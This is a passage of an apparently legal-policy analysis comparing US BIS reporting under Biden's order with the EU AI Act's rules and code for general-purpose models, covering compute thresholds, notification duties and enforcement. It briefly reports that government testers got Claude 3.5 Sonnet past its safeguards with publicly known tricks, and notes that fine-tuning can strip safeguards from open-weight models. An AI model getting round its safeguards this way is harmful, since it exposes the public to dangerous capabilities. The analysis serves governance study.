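The company would not have owed the test results until late February under BIS's draft rule, whereas under the code the AI Office normally has them on the day of release. If the company uses the permitted delay of 15 business days, the gap shrinks to about two weeks, but it must still promptly give the AI Office its reasons for going ahead with the release.

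The AI Office does not approve the report before the model goes on sale, so Europe has no licensing system for models in this sense either. But the office does have a written justification from the company, which BIS would not necessarily have had, and can use it against the company if something goes wrong.

The public learns less than the AI Office does, but still more than Americans learned from the BIS survey. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details.

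### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. When the Commission announced the first signatories, Kroet (2025) counted 26 in Euronews, so at least four of them are no longer listed.

Many of the signatories are small companies that probably have no systemic-risk model, so the total is not a good measure of how widely the safety chapter applies. In the opening statement of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have Article 55 duties, much the same small group that BIS expected its draft rule to cover.

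Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must still show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

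Kaplan had a point, at least about the wording of Article 55, which does not mention outside evaluators, a report due on the day of release or an executive in charge of risk. The code includes all three. The drafters based the model report partly on Article 56, which is about codes of practice, so it is doubtful that a company that has not signed the code must produce one in the same form. But refusing to sign is an odd response to legal uncertainty, because it leaves a company with only the general wording of Article 55 to follow.

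### What a company that has not signed must show

A provider that does not follow the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Meta can therefore use different methods from Google, but it has to convince the Commission that they are adequate.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that has not signed the code compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how it works. The code is therefore more important than its voluntary status implies, because a company that rejects it may still end up explaining to officials, measure by measure, why its own approach is just as good.

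The first evidence from enforcement supports this. In August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He was describing what he had seen as an adviser, and the AI Office may not put it so bluntly. If he is right, though, the code is close to being the standard for all providers.

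When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might also shape expectations outside the EU.

A company that disagreed with the AI Office could still argue in court that Article 55 requires less than the code does. It might well win on some details, such as the five random samples. It would have a much harder time defending a decision to do no outside testing, no risk estimate and no repeat assessment after adding safeguards, because a judge would ask what state-of-the-art testing looks like, and the company's main competitors would all have signed a code that describes it.

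### What changed in 2026

The Commission still offers the July 2025 version of the code. The chairs had asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and a way to make emergency updates in rare cases.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Articles 53 to 55, but it rewrote the paragraph on how the EU assesses codes of practice. The Commission now decides whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. The Commission could previously also approve a code through a formal legal act, which gave the code general validity throughout the EU. The new paragraph omits that option, so the code is now a little less likely to become binding on companies that reject it.

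Most of the other developments have been about interpretation. Signatories formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of the commitment on responsibility within companies. That commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the arrangement works.

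The study concentrates on this division of roles because it most needs clarification. The study's main tool for companies is a detailed checklist. A company can satisfy the code by giving the monitoring job to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development, so that whoever wants to release the model is not also responsible for reporting its dangers. Larger banks have separated roles in a similar way for years. The order did not regulate how companies organised themselves, and BIS could at most have asked about it.

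### One bad test result under both sets of rules

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons. Forty volunteers with no training in biology try to plan how to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, and half of them are allowed to use the model. Of the 20 with the model, 14 produce a workable plan, compared with three of the 20 without it.

Under the order, the company had to report this result to BIS when asked, along with any steps it had taken to address it. If it had done nothing, it could report that and release the model anyway. Officials would have known about the danger and could have warned other agencies or pressed the company in private, but section 4.2(a) did not give them the power to demand a fix.

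The company could also have avoided a bad result by never running the test, at least until NIST issued its guidance.

Article 55 closes that gap. A provider that does not test for an obvious systemic risk is in breach, and one that gets a result like this must act on it. Releasing the model unchanged would almost certainly be illegal, but the article does not prescribe a particular remedy, and a company might argue that a brief warning to users was enough.

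The company could not make that argument under the code. If its criteria treated help for novices as unacceptable, it would have to hold the model back while it worked on the problem. Suppose it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that blocks suspicious answers, and repeats the study with new volunteers. This time four of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed, as do three of the 20 without it, the same number as before.

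The study is too small to settle the matter, although the result looks good. With four successes out of 20, the true success rate could be as high as about 44% at the usual 95% confidence level. The volunteers may also have been worse than a determined attacker at getting round the filter. The code lists large enough samples among the signs of a sound evaluation, and it requires safeguards that hold up against people trying to defeat them. A careful company would therefore run a bigger study and hire experts to attack the safeguards before deciding.

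The answer also depends on how the company plans to release the model, which the code requires companies to take into account. If customers can reach the model only through the company's own servers, the filter stays in place and the company can improve it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and train away its refusals, so the first result, 14 out of 20, is the better guide to the risk.

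Even under the code, the company initially decides whether to release a model. The AI Office receives the figures with and without safeguards, along with the company's reasons, and can challenge them afterwards.

### Whether a voluntary code weakens a binding law

Critics can reasonably object that, after Parliament and the Council passed a binding law, the Commission let a voluntary code written with substantial industry input settle what the law means in practice. Companies had an incentive to push for commitments they were already meeting. This worry has some basis, because the code's safety framework resembles documents the big labs had already published.

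Parts of the code are also fairly lenient. A company can skip some steps, including giving outside evaluators free access after release, if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify as one without having gone through the code's assessment, provided the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to doubt its safety.

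In November 2026 three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to check what companies claim about their test results and use of computing power.

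The legal reply to the first objection is that the code does not replace Article 55. Samwald and colleagues wrote in its opening objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could complete every step, release a dangerous model and still break the law. The Commission cannot waive the duty by endorsing a weak code, because only the legislators can change the article and only the Court of Justice can finally interpret it.

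The code also has practical value. Without it, a company would have had only the instruction to assess and mitigate risks, and its lawyers would have interpreted those words in the way that suited it. The code commits signatories to specific measures they might otherwise have avoided, such as keeping an unacceptably risky model off the market and giving outsiders access to a version without its usual safeguards. Meta complained that the code demanded too much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry wrote it for its own convenience. Even the open letter called for full enforcement of the code.

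These replies mostly succeed, but they do not address how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could get identical results in the bioweapons study, set different thresholds, reach opposite decisions, and both claim to have followed the code. The drafters may have had little choice, since in 2025 there was no agreed figure for how much of this risk society should tolerate, and they had no democratic mandate to choose one. Still, the code lets the people with the most to gain from releasing a model make the first judgement about whether it is safe enough.

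The code gives the AI Office a way to start checking companies' self-declarations. It can ask a signatory for a much larger random sample of the inputs and outputs from any relevant test and compare them with the company's account. This would expose a misleading description of the results, but would be less likely to reveal that the company had designed an easy test. To find that out, the AI Office would have to run its own tests.

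## One training run measured against 10^26 and 10^25

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, while Biden's order was in effect and a few days before the AI Act entered into force. Unlike many of its competitors, Meta published the size of its training data, so anyone can work out the model's training compute and compare it with both thresholds.

### The calculation

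The usual way to estimate the computation used to train a large language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer providers the same formula. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

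Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's training run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 38% of the US threshold of 10²⁶. If the AI Act and BIS's draft rule had both applied when Meta trained the model, Meta would have had to notify the Commission, but this run alone would not have required it to notify BIS.

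The guidelines also let providers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold would need 11.5 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its full theoretical speed. Real clusters never reach that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, the same cluster would need about 29 days. It would train Llama 3.1 405B in 11 days and reach the EU threshold in less than three.

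The American threshold is ten times the European one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. It takes about 20 months at fourfold growth and 15 months at sixfold.

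### What each number does

The US threshold of 10²⁶ was an interim trigger for reporting, and crossing it did not legally classify a model as dangerous. BIS kept 10²⁶ in its draft rule, but wrote in the Federal Register that later updates might limit how many more companies had to report. It evidently expected to raise the threshold as training runs grew. Some US states have since put 10²⁶ into their own laws.

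Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That classification triggers the duties to test, secure and report on the model.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

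Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ was low enough to cover a model of that size. The American threshold of 10²⁶ was about five times GPT-4's total and was aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can start before any training does, because the Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate their total training compute before the main pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is below 10²⁵ must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total exceeds the threshold.

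The notice should contain the estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.8 × 10²⁵, and explain how the provider reached it. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A company could therefore honestly estimate 9.0 × 10²⁴ for a model that used 1.1 × 10²⁵, and not have to give notice even though the model was over the 10²⁵ threshold.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite crossing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which it can support with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as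 a way of managing a systemic risk that already exists. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model treated safeguards the same way.

The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and they end only when it tells the provider that it has accepted them. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider respond. A provider whose arguments are accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

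Meta would probably have lost this argument in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models available. It would have a much better chance now, because the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Because Llama 3.1 405B was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply for that model, so the comparison might be with models three years newer.

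A company that notified the Commission promptly is in a more awkward position if its model has since fallen behind. Article 52 has a procedure for reassessing models that the Commission itself placed in the upper tier, but none for models that entered it through the presumption.

### Models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of upper-tier models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

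The Commission can start this process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. If the Commission does designate it, the duties apply from the moment the provider is informed. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

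If a company crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. The duties still apply from the day the model met the condition, and the company can be fined for failing to notify.

The order had nothing equivalent to designation. BIS could have sent a survey to the developer of a dangerous model below 10²⁶, but its draft rule would not have required that developer to report the model unprompted.

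### What counts towards the total

BIS's draft rule applied to "any AI model training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, while the AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Under the AI Act, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Under the American draft, the company could have said that it had done two runs, both too small to report.

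BIS might not have accepted this. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" and expressly included fine-tuning, so it could have treated the whole sequence as one process. The order itself referred to the compute used to train a model, which also favours adding the stages together. The final rule would have needed to settle the point, because developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

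The American count included integer operations, which use whole numbers. The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model using only integer operations could claim a total of zero. This gap is mostly theoretical, since developers train large models mainly with floating-point numbers and the Commission could designate such a model anyway. The guidelines count every floating-point operation equally, so developers cannot reduce their European total by using less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

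The guidelines go into much more detail than BIS did about which computation to include. If a company generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out evaluations, red-team testing, failed experiments and research that only taught its staff how to train models more efficiently.

The most important exclusion covers distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible.

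Suppose the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes one trillion of those tokens, that adds about 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total of 7.1 × 10²⁴ stays below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the teacher writes all 15 trillion, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the student is presumed to belong in the upper tier. A developer can therefore use a moderate amount of generated text to pass on a good deal of a large model's ability to a student that never triggers a notice.

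### When someone else modifies the model

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and train it further. Under the EU guidelines, the cutoff for becoming a provider this way is one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and equivalent to training on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

Almost no ordinary customisation comes close to meeting the Commission's test for modified models. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.01 per cent of the original training run. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A company whose changes to an upper-tier model do meet it becomes the provider of another upper-tier model and has to notify the Commission.

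The rule is stricter for a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute. It must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for an upper-tier model. If Meta had kept its figures secret, companies building on Llama could have become providers after about a quarter as much additional training as they need now. It is strange that customers bear the burden of the original developer's secrecy.

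A more serious weakness is that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Someone who did this to Llama would make it much more dangerous while using far less compute than the one-third threshold. The Commission in effect expects the original provider to foresee such changes in its own risk assessment. This is reasonable for a company that publishes its weights, but it means nobody has upper-tier duties for the modified version itself.

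The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new compute to its total. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that under the earlier working paper, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model. Under the final wording, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations before release would cross the 10²⁵ threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it.

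### Two uses for 10²³

Both systems also use a threshold of 10²³. The order applied it to specialised biological models, while the EU uses it to help identify general-purpose models.

The Commission based its figure of 10²³ operations on the compute typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The working paper had suggested 10²², but the Commission then dropped several models that academics and non-profit groups had trained only for research, and raised the figure.

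A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside Chapter V, however far its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The table compares Llama with three hypothetical models.

| Model | Training compute | BIS's plans in 2024 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No notice | Presumed to be in the upper tier |
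| Small chatbot | 5 × 10²³ | No notice | Lower tier |
| Model trained on DNA sequences | 5 × 10²³ | Separate biological survey | Probably outside Chapter V |
| Weather model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Quarterly notice | Outside Chapter V |

The DNA model is the most worrying case. Even if it could help design a pathogen, the European rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply to it. The American rules would at least have required its developer to report on it.

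### How many models have crossed each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ operations. Some second-hand reports in 2026 put the number at 12, and others at more than 30. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so some writers may have confused the two counts.

The list appears to date from mid-2025, and most of its figures are rough estimates. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision, including the one for Llama 3.1 405B. For many others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

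Epoch gives a figure for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, came later.

The true number today is almost certainly higher, though nobody outside the companies can check this properly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with ten in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The largest known run in September 2026 was still that of a 2025 model, probably more because developers disclose so little than because their newer models are no larger.

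*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date. That list would be a better guide than outside estimates.

### Whether any model crossed 10²⁶ under the order

No model released while the order stood appears to have crossed 10²⁶. BIS said in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The first released model to cross it in Epoch's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

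But the order applied to training, which happens before release. At 40% of full speed, a cluster twice as fast as the order's reporting threshold would need about 67 days to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if xAI had finished training on such a cluster as late as the last day of February, it would have started by Christmas and passed 10²⁶ operations around 7 January, two weeks before the revocation. On a slower cluster, it would have passed 10²⁶ earlier.

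xAI could have avoided crossing 10²⁶ before 20 January only by using the equivalent of about 270,000 H100 chips on this one model, which would have been extraordinary at the time. So unless Epoch's estimate is badly wrong, at least one training run very probably crossed the threshold while the order was in force. In that case, xAI would have had something to report if BIS had surveyed it, but the survey answers are confidential.

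### The case against 10²⁵

The best argument for raising the European threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, yet the presumption now covers models trained with one fiftieth of the compute of the largest known run. In early 2023 the threshold was about half of GPT-4's compute. Half of Grok 4's compute would be 2.5 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold.

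France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Epoch estimates that training Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a threefold increase in the threshold would free it from the presumption of systemic risk. But some independent experts also support a revision, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

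Other critics object to using compute at all. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, argues that factors beyond compute affect a model's capability, and factors beyond capability affect its risk. The think tank CERRE (2025) calls thresholds based on a single quantity a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technical method. The Act's original rules for AI systems depended on what people used the systems for.

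In Epoch's own checks, the benchmark scores of Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, suggested that its training had used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but it had actually used 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. Reasoning models add another problem, because they do better by computing for longer when they answer a question, and that computation doesn't count as training.

### The case for keeping it

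*Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Its critics have not offered a metric with the same practical advantages. If the threshold were a benchmark score, a company could stay out of the upper tier by deliberately doing badly on the test.

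This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, but it does not show that the filter should be set at 10²⁵. The better argument for that threshold is that a model does not become safer because a rival trains a larger one.

Better algorithms strengthen this argument. As algorithms improve, a regulator who wanted to catch the same level of danger every year would have to lower the threshold. A regulator who wanted to cover only the leading models would have to raise it, because training runs keep growing. Most of the disagreement about the number is about which of these goals the law is meant to serve. The definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the goal is to cover the leading models, while the definition of systemic risk, with its concern for public health and safety, suggests the goal is to catch danger.

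The burden of a threshold that is too low is also fairly limited. A provider whose model is clearly behind the frontier can rebut the presumption, and Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers, most of them large companies. The burden will grow if the forecasts of hundreds of models are right, because the AI Office would have to read all those notices and rebuttals. If the threshold is too high, the Commission would have to find dangerous models itself and designate them one at a time.

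The most sensible change would be to raise the compute threshold and add capability tests for models below it. Raising the threshold alone would make the presumption fit the Act's definition better, but it would also make efficient models like Qwen even easier to miss.

### Where the review stands

The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to change the threshold by delegated act, separately from the wider reform of EU digital rules that became the Digital Omnibus.

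In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on how to classify models by compute, capabilities and reach. One of them, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, made a non-binding proposal to review the compute threshold regularly, with continuing advice from regulators and experts.

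By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That is a poor combination, because the Commission would need the criteria to identify capable models that fall below a raised threshold.

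Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens more models were expected to cross it within months. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and the official text of Article 51 still set it at 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers.

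## Who enforces: the Commerce Department's bureau and the EU AI Office

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the EU AI Office both lack the independence of a central bank. BIS ultimately answers to the president, and the AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, makes every reference to the AI Office a reference to the European Commission.

Their powers over companies are much less alike. BIS could make a company answer questions. The Commission can also test the company's model, fine the company and have the model withdrawn from the market.

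### A company that ignored BIS

If a company ignored the January 2024 survey from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau could issue a subpoena, a formal legal demand for the answers, under the rules in its *Industrial Base Surveys*. If the company ignored the subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the judge could punish further refusal as contempt of court.

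Asking BIS for more time did not suspend a company's deadline, and extensions were generally for two weeks at most. A company that gave only totals where BIS had asked for specifics did not comply.

The criminal penalty is small. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) punishes wilful refusal to comply with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, probably raises the maximum fine for a convicted company to $200,000, which is still a tiny fraction of what a large training run costs. Executives would have had more reason to worry about prison, though prosecutors would have had to prove that they refused wilfully.

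Contempt of court was the stronger threat, because section 705 sets no limit on the penalty and a judge can fine a company for every day it refuses to comply. But the government had to persuade the judge first, which would have given the company a chance to argue that the Defense Production Act did not cover AI safety.

The company could also have raised narrower objections. BIS may not ask for data that another federal agency already holds in adequate form. BIS also acknowledged in the Federal Register that, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industry surveys.

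Section 705's inspection and testimony powers could in principle have allowed an official to visit a data centre to check a company's report of a computing cluster, or to question a safety researcher under oath. BIS is not publicly known to have done either. The government may inspect property, which arguably includes a model's weights, but the statute has no rules on giving inspectors a working copy. A court might well have decided that weeks of experiments on a model went beyond inspecting it.

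These powers depend on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* records that in December 2025 Congress moved the Act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. Section 705 gives the president its information-gathering power for two years after the Act ends, but the research service does not list the section among the provisions exempt from expiry. A company that received a survey during a lapse could therefore dispute whether it had to answer.

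### What BIS could do with the answers

BIS keeps survey answers confidential even if the company does not ask it to. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security can release an answer only after deciding that keeping it secret would be against the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to give one.

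It is less clear whether BIS could show the answers to other agencies. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to publish or disclose them but doesn't define "disclose". Until 1992, the section had a separate paragraph that barred officials from passing certain price-control records from the Korean War era to most other federal agencies. If Congress thought it needed that paragraph, the ordinary rule probably allows some sharing within the government. BIS also does many of its surveys at the request of the armed services and other agencies, which would be odd if it couldn't tell them anything.

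Because of this secrecy, BIS could not have warned the public without a formal decision by the Under Secretary, even if a company had reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But companies would have been much less willing to describe their security weaknesses to an agency that might publish them.

BIS could do very little about the model itself. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives it no power to order a company to add safeguards, delay a release or withdraw a product. Section 706 lets the government ask a court for an injunction, but only against a violation of the Act, and releasing a dangerous model does not violate it. A judge could have ordered the company to complete its questionnaire, but the company could have kept selling the model.

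BIS also runs US export controls, under a different statute, but the order's reporting scheme did not draw on them.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had a better chance of examining models directly. The department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order and placed the institute inside NIST.

On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute and its British counterpart would work together to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to fine companies, stop a release because of what it found, or compel other companies to sign.

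Its first published results, in November 2024, show how this worked. The American and British institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, including its biological and hacking abilities and its safeguards. In most of the American safeguard tests, publicly known tricks got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The institutes published their report four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic had heard from outside testers before the launch, which BIS's draft rule would not have guaranteed, but the decision to launch was entirely Anthropic's.

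The institute survived Trump's revocation of the order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept it as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and focused its work on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also gave it a new job, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with it.

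The voluntary testing outlasted the compulsory reporting because the agreements did not depend on the order and the companies benefited from them. Government testers can draw on weapons expertise that a private lab may find hard to hire.

### The AI Office's powers, article by article

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission therefore has to establish when a model first went on the market before it can enforce the rules against its provider.

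The powers are in Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, with the fines in Article 101.

| Article | Main content |
|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
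| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it |
| 93 | The Commission can require safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| 94 | Providers have procedural rights |
| 101 | The Commission can fine providers |

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) counted only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. A provider of a general-purpose model does not have to deal with 27 regulators, and it cannot benefit from a lenient one in the country where it has its European office.

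The AI Office can learn about problems from sources other than the provider. For example, a software company that builds on a model can complain under Article 89 if it notices that the model's provider is hiding a problem. The scientific panel can also send an alert if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The panel's rules, published by EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority of its members to back an alert.

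### A company that ignores the AI Office

The first formal step against a provider that has not supplied information is a request for it. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" instead. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

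The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request for information, even through negligence. Under the American rules, the same company risked a criminal fine of $10,000, or perhaps $200,000, and only if it wilfully refused to comply.

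The Commission probably cannot fine a company for each day it ignores a request, as an American judge could for contempt. The sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power covers only ordinary fines. The article mentions "periodic penalty payments", the EU's term for fines that accumulate until a company complies, only in its instructions for calculating an amount. The Commission might have to fine the company, ask again and start another case.

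### Getting access to the model

The AI Office can test a model itself, but must first consult the AI Board. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two permitted reasons: to judge whether a provider complies when the information it gave under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of an upper-tier model.

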